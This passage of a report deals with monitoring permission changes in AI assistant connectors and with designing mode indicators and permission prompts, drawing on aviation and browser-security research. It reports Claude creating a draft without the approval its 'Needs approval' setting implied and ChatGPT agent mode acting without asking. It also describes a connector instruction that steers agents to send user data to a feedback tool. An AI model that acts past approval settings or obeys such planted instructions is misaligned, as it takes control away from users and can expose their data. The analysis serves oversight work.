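The 37% is probably too low in one respect, because the two directories held only 1,442 connectors when tracking began, so many of the 2,517 must have been added later and had less time to change. It's also unclear how much of Claude's directory PromptArmor covered. PromptArmor counted 535 connectors there at the end of June, but Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives over 950 four weeks later.

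The 21 read-only connectors that gained write tools are under 1% of the total, but they matter most to anyone who approved a connector because it could only read. Sixteen were in ChatGPT and five in Claude.

### The Dropbox connector, line by line

Dropbox isn't one of those 21, because its connector could already write on the first day. It still changed in every respect that PromptArmor listed for it:

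| | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Gives the model instructions | No | Yes |

The total number of tools tripled, but that line is the least useful for judging risk. If the destructive tools are counted among those that can write, nine of the 16 new tools are read-only. Those nine should still be reviewed, since a new reading tool may open material that the old ones couldn't.

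The number of tools that can write rose from three to ten. An administrator who approved the connector knew it could change some things in Dropbox, and may have accepted this because the three original tools could do little damage if the model misused them. That judgment doesn't cover the seven new ones. A monitor that sent an alert only when a connector first became able to write would have missed this change.

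The four destructive tools should get attention first. In ChatGPT, OpenAI applies the "destructive" label to actions that can delete or overwrite something. The label doesn't show whether Dropbox keeps the old version of a file or for how long, which determines how serious the loss is. A user can find out by creating a dummy file, having the assistant delete it and trying to recover it.

The rise from zero scopes to eight is harder to interpret. A connector with three tools that could write must already have had some access to Dropbox, so the zero probably means that its listing named no scopes. The eight scopes could be new access or existing access that the provider has now declared. An administrator can find out which by comparing the consent screen, or the permissions shown in a user's Dropbox account, before and after the change.

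Catching new instructions also requires reading the text itself. PromptArmor gives the example of Aleph, whose connector includes an instruction for agents to call a feedback tool whenever another tool returns wrong or incomplete results. The feedback could include sensitive data the user was working on. Checking the number of tools and their markings would not reveal this.

None of these lines shows whether the assistant can use the seven new write tools unattended, which depends on each user's permission mode.

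### What the averages imply for 40 connectors

If an organization has 40 connectors that behave like the average in PromptArmor's count, about 15 would change within six weeks (40 × 931 ÷ 2,517), and together they would gain about 27 tools. The overall rate of one change every nine minutes implies about 107 changes to those 40 connectors over the same period, or two to three a day. A read-only connector would gain a write tool about once every 18 weeks.

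Few organizations would see anything like this, because the changes are unevenly spread. Of the 2,517 connectors, 1,586 (63%) didn't change at all. PromptArmor names 18 vendors whose connectors changed a total of 1,898 times, which is 28% of the changes implied by the title, or 48% of those in the published categories. Datadog alone made 310 changes, more than seven a day.

An organization with Datadog, Monday.com, Slack, GitHub and Dropbox among its 40 connectors could have faced as many as 758 changes from those five vendors. That figure combines Claude and ChatGPT, so a customer of only one would have seen fewer. Another organization, whose 40 connectors rarely change, might have seen no changes at all. An organization should therefore count the changes in its own connectors for a few weeks before setting a monitoring budget.

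PromptArmor suggests using a vendor's past changes as a guide to future ones. This could help decide how often to check each connector, but it doesn't show which changes will matter. Supermetrics isn't among the 18 busiest vendors, but its Claude connector went from read to write scopes in June, and that change could matter more than hundreds of reworded descriptions.

### A procedure for monitoring changes

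The procedure has four steps: save a baseline, compare it with later versions, sort the differences by consequence, and suspend the new access or ask for approval again.

The baseline should contain the complete definition of every tool, including its name, description, inputs and markings. It should also contain the connector's instructions, server address and scopes, each tool's approval setting, and the name of the person who approved this version. Long lists arrive in pages, and if the provider changes something between pages, the copy can contain duplicates or gaps. Model Context Protocol advises clients that need a consistent copy to fetch the list again from the beginning. If users have different scopes, the organization needs a baseline for each group.

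Software can automatically compare the current set of tools with the baseline to find which tools are new and which are missing. For tools in both sets, it compares the definitions word by word. A renamed tool will look like one removal and one addition, and it's safest to treat it as new.

Someone should run the comparison on a schedule as well as whenever a notice arrives, because many changes may come without notice. With a daily check, a new tool can be in use for up to 24 hours before anyone knows about it. To prevent this, the organization has to block every tool that isn't in the baseline until someone approves it.

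Comparing definitions can't detect a change made only in the code. The provider can change what a tool does on the provider's server without changing the description. For the most consequential tools, someone should periodically repeat the harmless tests from the original inventory.

The differences then need sorting by what they allow the system to do. One possible scheme is:

| Difference | Example | Response |
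|---|---|---|
| The system can do something that is hard to undo | A new tool deletes files | Suspend the tool and ask for approval |
| The system can write or send where it could only read | Scopes go from read to write | Suspend the new access and ask for approval |
| The system can collect more data or send it elsewhere | A new input, or a different server address | Suspend the changed tool until someone checks where the data goes |
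| The model may use a tool in new situations | A new description or instruction | Have a person read the old and new text side by side |
| The system can read the same data in another way | A second search tool | Record it for a regular review |
| The system can no longer do something | The provider removes a tool | Tell the people who rely on it |

Suspending the new tool is usually better than disconnecting the whole service, because the approved tools can keep working. Some products may only let an administrator switch the whole connector on or off. The choice then depends on whether the organization can do without the service for a day or two.

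A limit on the whole connector can make this easier because it can also cover tools the provider hasn't written yet. For example, GitHub offers a read-only mode for its connector, which about 17% of users had turned on, according to the March post on the Model Context Protocol blog. If GitHub adds a write tool and applies the mode to it, those users won't get the tool, so nobody has to review it for them.

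The baseline should change only after someone has approved the new version. If the software saves each new list automatically, an unapproved tool will trigger one alert and then become part of the baseline, so later comparisons won't flag it.

### Whether people would ignore the alerts

An organization that sent alerts for every change would probably teach its staff to dismiss them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may pay more attention to less frequent, broader requests, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disagreeing with the design.

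Sorting changes reduces the number of alerts. Suppose the organization alerts someone only when a read-only connector gains a write tool (PromptArmor counted 21 cases), a provider reclassifies a tool as able to write (12), a new tool is destructive (196, counting only ChatGPT) or a connector requests a new scope (86). Forty average connectors would then produce about five alerts in six weeks, compared with 107 if every change triggered one. An organization that uses the busiest connectors would get more, but it could combine each connector's changes from one day into a single alert.

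This depends heavily on accurate sorting. If a language model does it, some risky tools may get through, as they did in Yan's test of tool labels. Software can detect some changes by exact matching, without a model, such as a new scope or a new destructive marking. Changes to descriptions and instructions are harder to sort, and a model could pick out which of those a person should read first.

An ignored alert does less harm if the software has already suspended the tool, because the new access stays off. But suspension may stop someone's work, and a team with a deadline will press for a quick approval. Suspension is therefore best kept for the first three rows of the table, where a mistake could do the most damage.

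### When the vendor changes a default

A comparison of tool lists would not have detected Claude Code's move to auto mode, because Anthropic changed who approves actions but did not change the tools. It made the change in stages over about seven months.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to enable it with a command and then switch to it, and it was off by default in the desktop app. Administrators could disable it for the command-line version and the VS Code extension. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do less damage.

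On August 7 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and it began making the change on August 14. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps.

| Stage | Who heard about it | Whose settings stayed the same | What administrators could do in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, March | Nobody needed a notice, since users enabled the mode themselves | Everyone's | Disable the mode |
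| Default in Claude Code, August 14 | Users with no chosen default got a notice in the product; users with another default might get one prompt offering the switch | Users with a pinned default, and Team members whose administrator had set one | Pin a default for everyone, or disable the mode |
| Default in most Claude apps, announced October 22 for the following week | Anthropic promised Enterprise administrators an email before their organizations changed | The announcement does not cover this | The announcement gives no new controls |

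Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude through its API or a cloud provider, to give their administrators time to review the change. Auto mode later became the default for terminal sessions on every plan. Administrators of Team plans had one week between the August announcement and the change. The announcement mentions notices to users in the product but no separate message to these administrators. An administrator who didn't use Claude Code might therefore have heard about the change from a colleague, or not at all.

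People who had never chosen a mode were the most exposed. On August 13, a blank setting meant Manual mode. The next day, it could mean auto mode in a new session, even though the settings file was identical. A baseline should record the mode that a new session actually starts in and whether someone chose it or the vendor supplied it, because the vendor can change any value that nobody chose.

An administrator can prevent such surprises by pinning the settings that matter, but a vendor may change a default for good reason. Anthropic argues that auto mode blocks more dangerous commands than people do. If that is right, an organization that pinned manual approval would have kept the weaker protection. Pinning still lets the administrator decide when to switch and tell users beforehand.

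### Connectors that administrators turn on for everyone

An employee's assistant can also gain a connector that the employee never approved. Anthropic lets administrators authorize a connector once, through their organization's identity provider, the service that handles staff sign-ins. Employees then get access based on their groups, and the connector already works when they first log in. Anthropic advertises this as "zero-touch setup for the end user".

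This means the employee never sees a consent screen that would have told them about the access, and someone who never connected a service has good reason to think their assistant can't reach it. Access may change again when the employee moves to another department, because a new group can bring new connectors. The person who updates the group may work in human resources or IT support and know nothing about the assistant. The baseline should therefore include group membership, and a change in membership should trigger the same comparison as a change in the tools.

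Central control helps with monitoring because one administrator can review a new version for the whole organization, which is more realistic than expecting several hundred employees to read the list of tools. But one approval, or one missed change, then affects everyone. And although the administrator can give the new consent, employees still need to know what their assistant can now do.

### Access that keeps its name

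A permission can also become more consequential while its name and setting stay the same. Full Disk Access on Apple's Mac computers lets an app read nearly everything on the disk, including mail, messages and browsing history. On October 2, 2026, Apple warned that some developers were using it in ways that users didn't fully understand, and that the risks "will grow substantially" as AI agents become more capable and autonomous (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*). Apple promised new controls so that users could grant this access only through "very explicit user action". Three days later, Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple had given no date for the controls and hadn't explained how they would work.

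Apple's warning is about the kind of app that now has the permission, and doesn't say that the permission covers more files than before. A backup app copies files to another disk, while an agent with the same permission can read a private message, decide that it's relevant to a task and pass its contents to another service. The settings page shows the same switch in the same position for both.

Apple described Full Disk Access as a way to let backup apps work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called that "nonsense" and listed app launchers, a newsreader and a football game among the apps on one Mac that had the permission. Voorhees still agrees that the concern about agents is well founded. However, strict controls aimed at agents could interfere with many ordinary apps.

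Gruber suggests that iPhones have given people the wrong expectations. An iPhone user can accept every request from an outside app without letting it read their email or encrypted messages, but a Mac user who does the same gives the app access to almost the whole disk. People who assume Apple wouldn't let them grant anything truly dangerous may click OK without worrying. Gruber did not measure this effect, but asked Apple store employees to report whether they were seeing more complaints.

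A journalist's complaint about Muse, an agent made by Meta, may have prompted the warning. Jason Aten wrote that Muse had read and uploaded private messages without permission. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found the account confusing. Meta said that Muse needed both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. Aten had declined the connector but later found it enabled, and he seemed to have turned Full Disk Access on and then off. A developer who tried to reproduce the events concluded that Aten must have granted the access at some point. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Muse ignored a refusal, the Mac failed to withdraw the access, or Aten misremembered the steps.

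Monitoring can cover this kind of change if the baseline records which app holds each permission and what the app does with it. When an update adds an agent to an app, someone should review the app's existing permissions as if they were new requests. The same applies to built-in assistants. In the Golden Gate version of macOS, Heer notes, users have to exclude an app if they don't want Siri or Apple Intelligence to access it.

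## Showing the system's current state on screen

When an administrator approves a connector's new deletion tool, the people using the assistant may not know about it. They need to see what the assistant can do when they give it a task, because most of them won't open an inventory or a settings page first. Designers of cockpits and web browsers faced the same problem decades ago, and researchers have measured how often people notice what is on the screen.

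### Four ways to show a change

Suppose the assistant that writes to Dana moves from drafting emails to sending them without approval. Its designer can show the change in four ways, separately or together.

A permanent indicator, such as the words "Can send email without asking" beside the text box, stays on screen as long as the state lasts. Someone who comes back from lunch or takes over a colleague's session can still find it. However, people stop looking at things that are always there.

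Users are more likely to look at a signal that appears when a capability changes, such as a notice that the assistant can now send messages, because it is new. But only people looking at the screen at that moment will see it. In Claude Code, for example, a user who dismissed the one-time notice about auto mode a month ago has to rely on the status bar.

The interface could look different in each mode, for example by showing a colored frame around the assistant whenever it can send messages unattended. Users wouldn't have to read anything, though they would have to learn what the color means. This works for two or three modes but not for every combination of permissions. Ten tools with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, so the designer has to choose which differences to show this way. The best candidates are unattended actions that are hard to undo.

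A statement of what the system cannot do, such as "This assistant can't send email", helps people who expect too much, like the WildChat users who asked a text-only chatbot to open links. It is the hardest of the four to keep true. An assistant without an email tool may still be able to send email through a Python program that finds a stored sign-in. If the designer later adds email sending and removes the statement, users have to notice that it is gone.

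### An autopilot window with two meanings

On the evening of January 20, 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board, according to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

The pilots of an A320 could set the autopilot's descent as an angle or as a rate. A button switched between the two modes, but both used the same knob and showed the number in the same small window. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* explains that "-3.3" meant a descent at 3.3 degrees, while "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate for that approach, and hit a mountain roughly 45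 seconds later.

The investigators could not establish the reason with certainty. In the chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident*, they judged it "quite probable" that the crew had confused the modes or made an error in setting the value, and "very improbable" that the control unit had malfunctioned. They also listed causes unrelated to the window. The two pilots spoke little and skipped required checks. A late change of plan suddenly increased their workload, and both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The aircraft had no alarm to warn them that the ground was close. The accident is good evidence that an ambiguous display can contribute to a disaster, but not that it can cause one by itself.

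The window showed a decimal point in only one of the two modes, and a label near the number gave the active mode. The crew could have seen both, so the window did not hide the difference in the sense of V and R. The autopilot was still modal by Raskin's test, because the crew's attention was elsewhere. The commission concluded that the display suited normal flight but could not adequately warn a crew that had made an error.

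In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the commission asked for an unambiguous number in the usual units, and later displays show the descent rate as "-3300". The equivalent for an AI assistant is to name the action ("sends without asking") rather than the mode ("Auto"). The commission also wanted the target value on the main flight display, where pilots could compare their command with its result. It criticized small text codes that pilots have to look at directly and decode. It did not expect training to solve the problem, because distractions could recur "whatever the level of training may be".

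One certification condition quoted in the FAA's account applies almost word for word to AI agents. The autopilot had to show the crew its active mode, and the position of the mode button was "not an acceptable means" of doing so. A mode button, like a switch on an assistant's settings page, shows what someone selected, which can differ from what the system is doing.

### Which signals pilots notice

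Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, recreated the suspected error with 12 airline pilots in a simulator at MIT. They told the pilots that the study was about landings in poor visibility. The pilots flew three approaches normally. On the fourth, an experimenter playing the co-pilot selected a descent of 3,200 feet per minute when the pilot had asked for a descent angle of 3.2 degrees.

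One pilot noticed immediately and asked for the mode to be corrected. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six did not take control until they were about 500 feet above the ground, after losing about 2,800 feet, which would have meant a crash at Strasbourg. Four did nothing before the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

All 12 pilots commented on the fast descent, so they had noticed that something was wrong. But only two noticed the mode labels, and only after they had acted. Some asked for a slightly shallower angle, which made sense only in the mode they thought they were in. The pilots were watching speed, height and rate of descent, and they tried to explain strange readings without questioning the mode.

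The simulation was harder than a real flight in some respects. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used this kind of transparent display, and no real co-pilot was checking their work. Trained crews would probably do better, but they do make the same error. Johnson and Pritchett describe two earlier approaches, at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, in which A320 crews selected a rate instead of an angle and recovered in time. At Gatwick, a ground-proximity alarm, which Air Inter had not fitted to its A320s, sounded before the pilot abandoned the approach.

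Pilots also lose track of modes when no single display is the cause. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots fly a 60-minute route from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had experience with this kind of automated cockpit, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers planned events and questions to test whether each pilot knew what the automation was doing and would do next.

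Before takeoff, the researchers asked the 20 pilots how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which could push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Only one pilot could predict the full sequence of mode indications during the takeoff roll. Some pilots might have done better at the controls than they did when answering aloud, but the study also recorded errors in flight. Seven pilots, including five of the six trainees, entered a new target and then forgot to switch on the mode that would use it. Most of these omissions involved modes with buttons on a different panel from the one where pilots typed the target.

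Later in the flight, Sarter and Woods cut the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, though the delay was not timed precisely. The researchers concluded that "cueing by absence may not be a good technique" for signaling a problem.

Sarter and Woods also found signs of overconfidence. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot commented afterwards. In normal flights the pilots used a few familiar methods that worked, so they had little chance to discover the gaps in their knowledge. Users of an AI agent are in a similar position if they have needed it to do only a few things so far and it has always asked before doing them.

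In a later study, described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), researchers tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots and artificially changed some mode indications to see whether the pilots noticed. The pilots watched basic flight data far more than the mode indications, and they often missed automatic mode changes.

These findings favor putting an assistant's indicator where the user is already looking, which for the email assistant is the box where the user types the request. They also favor showing the consequence along with the mode. Just as a pilot who overlooks a two-letter code may still notice a rate of descent, a user who overlooks "Auto" may still notice "This reply will go to Dana without your review". The comparison is limited because pilots train for months and watch their instruments as part of their job, while someone using an email assistant may glance at it between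 meetings. The user usually has more time to read than a pilot, but may also leave before the assistant has finished.

### What people thought the padlock meant

For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of a site that used HTTPS, a protocol that protects data traveling between the browser and the site. The padlock meant only that the connection was secure. A criminal can use HTTPS on a fake banking site too, and will still receive any password a victim enters.

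*It builds trust with the customers*, a 2022 paper by the Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports a survey of 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. At the end of the survey, participants chose what the padlock meant from a list. Only 11% chose connection security alone. Another 59% chose it along with other meanings, such as that it was safe to enter data on the site, and 30% did not choose connection security.

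Earlier in the survey, the participants had judged a picture of an unfamiliar web shop. The researchers randomly varied the icon beside the address:

| Icon beside the address | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would probably continue with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 44% | 74% |
| Sliders, a common symbol for settings | 23% | 53% |
| No icon | about 27% | 50% |

About three-quarters of the people shown the version without a padlock didn't mention that it was missing, even though the researchers had just asked them to assess the shop's security. Outside a survey, probably even fewer people would notice the missing padlock. Only 17% of those who mentioned it would have continued, compared with 61% of those who didn't. When the padlock was present, 63% of those who didn't mention it would have continued, so the icon seems to have made almost no difference to most people. This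 comparison is less reliable than the one between the randomly assigned versions, because the groups here depend on what participants chose to write.

According to von Zezschwitz and colleagues, Schechter and colleagues removed the padlock and the "https" prefix in an earlier experiment with simulated online banking, and every participant still entered a password.

Browsers also used to show a company's legal name beside the address if the company had a special certificate. A user could in theory spot a fake bank by the missing name, but again had to notice that something was absent. Thompson and colleagues, who studied these names, argued that passive indicators like the padlock don't effectively help people make security decisions and that warnings would be more promising.

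Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that it would retire Chrome's padlock icon. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes the Chrome team's reasons. Google had already redesigned the icon in 2016 because people misunderstood it, yet in 2021 only 11% of participants in Google's research knew precisely what it meant. Nearly all phishing sites had also adopted HTTPS, so they showed the padlock too. In September 2023 Google replaced it with a sliders icon, which Bitdefender says the company chose partly "to emphasize that security should be the default state". TechSpot reported that Chrome would still warn users about insecure connections.

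An AI assistant's interface should mark the state that needs attention, since people rarely notice a missing signal. It is better to show a badge when the assistant can act unattended than to show an "Approval required" badge that disappears in auto mode. But if nearly every session runs in auto mode, the badge will be on screen all day, and users may learn to ignore it, as they do with frequent prompts. The designer can then reserve it for the most consequential actions, such as deleting files or sending email outside the company.

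The wording also matters. A badge such as "Protected" would invite the same overconfidence as the padlock. Among survey respondents who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it trusted the shop, compared with 75% of those who understood it. "Can't delete files" is a narrower claim that a user can test.

A short indicator can also link to a longer explanation, if people find it. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked participants where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, 50% clicked the padlock and 40% clicked the sliders. For either icon, at least half would have looked elsewhere, so an assistant's full list of permissions needs a visible label as well as an icon.

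### Settings and behavior in five commercial agents

A user can notice an indicator, understand it and still be misled if the system doesn't behave as shown. Michael and Roesner looked for such mismatches in their May and June walkthrough of five commercial agents. They set up each product in a clean environment with a new account, tested its settings, then revoked its access and tried the same tasks again.

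| Product | What a user might reasonably expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in chat | "Needs approval" means that a person approves each use | Claude sometimes approved an action itself |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Starting a new task ends the old task's access to a folder | The old task still had access when reopened |
| ChatGPT, in chat | It asks before using a connected service | It asked every time |
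| ChatGPT's agent mode | It asks in the same situations as chat | It acted without asking, and had no permission settings |
| Codex | An automatic reviewer works only if the user turns it on | This was correct, but the setting covered every tool in the session |

When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why it had created a draft without approval, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Users would expect from the setting's name that Claude would ask for approval separately. Claude's reasoning is still sensible, because someone who asks for a draft has already agreed to one, and a prompt would make them agree twice. If Anthropic wants Claude to infer consent for low-risk actions, it could give the setting a clumsy but accurate name, such as "Asks when your request doesn't make it clear".

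In Cowork, the permission request was misleading. It indicated that permission to delete files in a folder would end with the task. New tasks did start without the permission, but the old task stayed in the app's history and could use the permission again if the user reopened it. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently withdraw the access only by uninstalling the app or using the operating system's controls, where these existed. The history looked like a list of finished work, and nothing in it suggested that some tasks still had access to files.

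Confusing ChatGPT's two modes is closest to a classic mode error. Agent mode's remote browser looks different from the chat, but users can't tell from its appearance that the approval step is gone. A separate interface for each mode doesn't help unless people know what the difference means.

Michael and Roesner could not see inside any of the products, so they inferred the rules from settings, results and, for Claude only, the log of tool calls in the browser. The log is strong evidence that the draft needed no approval, but much weaker evidence of how Claude reached that decision, because the explanation came from Claude itself. The same request might also get a different result on another day, especially when a model makes the decision.

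The researchers could still reproduce the draft problem in July. Their paper cites articles from as late as September but doesn't mention a fix. Anthropic has since announced auto mode as the default for most Claude apps, but that doesn't mean "Needs approval" now always produces a prompt.

Anyone who relies on these settings should repeat the tests on the current version. For Claude, this means selecting "Needs approval", asking for a draft in several new sessions and checking whether an approval prompt appears. For Cowork, it means reopening an old task and asking it to read a dummy file in the folder.

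### OpenAI's risk labels and Lockdown Mode

On February 13, 2026, OpenAI introduced two measures, one that labels risky features and one that switches them off. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents both mainly as responses to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions, for example in a web page, to make an assistant misbehave or reveal private data.

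OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. *Elevated Risk labels*, an OpenAI help page, describes the icon as an exclamation mark inside a shield. The label means that a feature carries risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, and it usually comes with guidance, often behind a "Learn more" link. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the settings screen where a developer turns on network access. The screen also explains what will change, what the risks are and when access is appropriate.

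The settings screen is a good place to inform the person who grants network access, but people may rely on that access later without seeing the screen. A developer might turn it on in March and give Codex a task in June without reopening the settings. A colleague who works in the same setup may never have seen them. OpenAI intends to show the label "in a way that makes sense for each feature and product", which could include showing it in the conversation. But its only detailed example is the settings screen, and neither page describes a label that stays visible while the user types a request, so users can't count on seeing one in an ordinary conversation.

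The label can also disappear while Codex's network access stays exactly the same, because OpenAI plans to remove it from a feature once it decides that better security has sufficiently reduced the risk for general use. A user who had learned to read "no label" as "no network access" would then be wrong. This reverses the problem in the email example, because the screen changes while R stays the same.

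An unlabeled feature isn't necessarily harmless, either. The labels mainly concern network features and prompt injection, so a tool that might delete the wrong file could have no label. The labels also matter to administrators reviewing contracts, because the help page says OpenAI offers labeled features as optional early access, outside the standard warranties for its generally available services.

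Lockdown Mode reduces what ChatGPT can do. When OpenAI extended it to personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts in June, it listed the features that the mode limits or turns off:

- live web access
- images in responses
- Deep Research, including shopping research
- Agent Mode
- network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace
- live connectors
- file downloads

OpenAI describes these restrictions as deterministic, so they are enforced whenever a user turns the mode on, whereas the Elevated Risk label is only advisory. The mode also makes the assistant less useful, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most people.

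The name "Lockdown Mode" could still mislead, because administrators of an organization's workspace can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. One company's locked-down ChatGPT might have no apps, while another's could still change records in a sales database. An employee who moved between them would see the same mode name. People may also expect too much of the locked-down system, which can browse only stored copies of pages, so a user who asks for today's prices might get old ones.

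OpenAI explains where to turn on Lockdown Mode, but doesn't describe what a user sees in the conversation while it is active. A line in the conversation such as "Lockdown Mode: stored web pages only, calendar read-only" would be more useful than the name alone.

### A checklist for judging an indicator

An indicator should pass four tests, each of which someone can carry out without access to the model's internal workings.

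| Test | How to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate | Try the action on a harmless target in each state and compare the result with the screen | "Needs approval" is on, but Claude creates a draft without a prompt |
| It is visible when the user delegates a task | Stop users just before they send a request and ask what the assistant can do unattended | A warning appears only on the settings screen |
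| The software that enforces the limit drives it | Change the limit somewhere else, such as in an administrator's rules, and see whether the indicator follows | Gemini CLI lists 14 rules as active but doesn't apply them to shell commands |
| The model can't control it | Check that the model can't write to, cover or switch off the part of the screen that holds it | The only sign of the current mode is the assistant's own statement that it will ask first |

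The accuracy test needs to cover every way the system could perform an action, since "Can't read the Payroll folder" is false if the system can open the folder with a Python program. It should also check what the screen shows when a state begins and ends. Cowork, for example, would have passed a test that used only new tasks, because it failed only when someone reopened an old one.

Having the indicator on the screen isn't enough to pass the visibility test, since the pilots in the MIT simulator had the correct mode label in front of them. Users should answer in terms of actions, such as whether the assistant can send this email without asking, because someone can repeat the word "Auto" without knowing what it allows. A second version changes the state halfway through a task and measures how many people notice.

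The third test is hardest to pass when several pieces of software can affect the same command, as permission rules, the sandbox and the automatic reviewer can in Claude Code. An indicator that reads only one of them should name it, as in "Sandbox on", and not imply that it covers the rest. If the software can't determine the current state, the indicator should read "unknown", because leaving the last known value on screen would make a failed check look like a successful one.

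An indicator inside the chat would fail the fourth test, because the model writes most of what appears there. Web designers created a similar problem by putting pictures of padlocks in their pages. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an argument that this could train people to ignore the browser's own padlock. The indicator therefore belongs in a fixed part of the window that only the harness can change. The model can still explain the current mode if a user asks, but the user should be able to check its answer against the indicator.

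If an indicator fails the accuracy test and nobody can fix it quickly, the designer should replace it with a plain notice that the state is unknown. If the indicator were just removed, most users wouldn't notice it was missing.

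## Asking for permission so that people can judge

An indicator shows what an assistant could do next, but someone may still have to decide whether it should take a particular action. With permission prompts, users usually have to make that decision in the middle of other work. Whether their answer protects anyone depends on what the prompt shows and how many similar prompts they have already answered.

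### What a short command can hide

Suppose a coding agent asks for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. In one project, setup.py copies some settings into place. In another, it also deletes a folder. The two prompts are identical because they show only the command, not the code it runs, so even a user who reads the whole prompt can't tell whether they are approving the deletion.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) takes this command from one of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover at least 13 products. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the permission prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. A few reports belong to both groups.

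These counts can't show how often prompts fail, because people post reports when something has gone wrong, not when they refuse a bad command. Also, 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness without demonstrated harm.

A long command can be as hard to judge as a short one. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for the new word. The user had to decode several lines of shell code to learn that the script changed only that word. The prompt also included an option to skip approval for `sed -i`, the command that edits files in place, in the future. That option would have covered far more than this one edit.

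*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems and found that most ask people to judge single commands or calls. Some ask about larger units, such as a whole plan or a set of code changes.

### Android permissions and habituation

Phone makers tried asking for permission long before AI agents existed. In 2011, Android showed a list of an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the observed group, 42% didn't know the list existed.

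Each survey respondent also took a three-question quiz on what particular permissions meant, and only 3% answered every question correctly. To count as correct, an answer had to include all the correct choices and no wrong ones. About half of the answers contained at least one correct choice.

Some of the mistakes came from Android's headings. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents correctly answered that it let the app place calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. A heading that describes a consequence can mislead people if it is too broad.

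A fifth of the observed participants could describe in detail a time when the permission list had made them cancel an installation. Ten participants knew about the list but ignored it during the test, and three of these said they used to read it. One participant had stopped worrying about apps that asked for her location because so many did.

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas drops sharply by the second time someone sees a warning. The drop was smaller when the warning changed its appearance each time.

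People's decisions get worse too, though more slowly. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an experimental app store. They had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as one that let an app delete their photos. At first they rejected 87% of the apps that asked for one of these. By the end, students who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

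People are more likely to notice important text in a dialog if they have to interact with it before continuing. In an online task unrelated to security, people dismissed the same dialog repeatedly until its text changed to tell them to press "No" instead. The first time this happened, only 14% of those with an ordinary dialog pressed "No", compared with 73% of those who had to type out the relevant text before continuing. Typing is slow, so a designer can ask for it only before a few very consequential actions.

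### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people catch a dangerous command among many harmless ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

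The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of them caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
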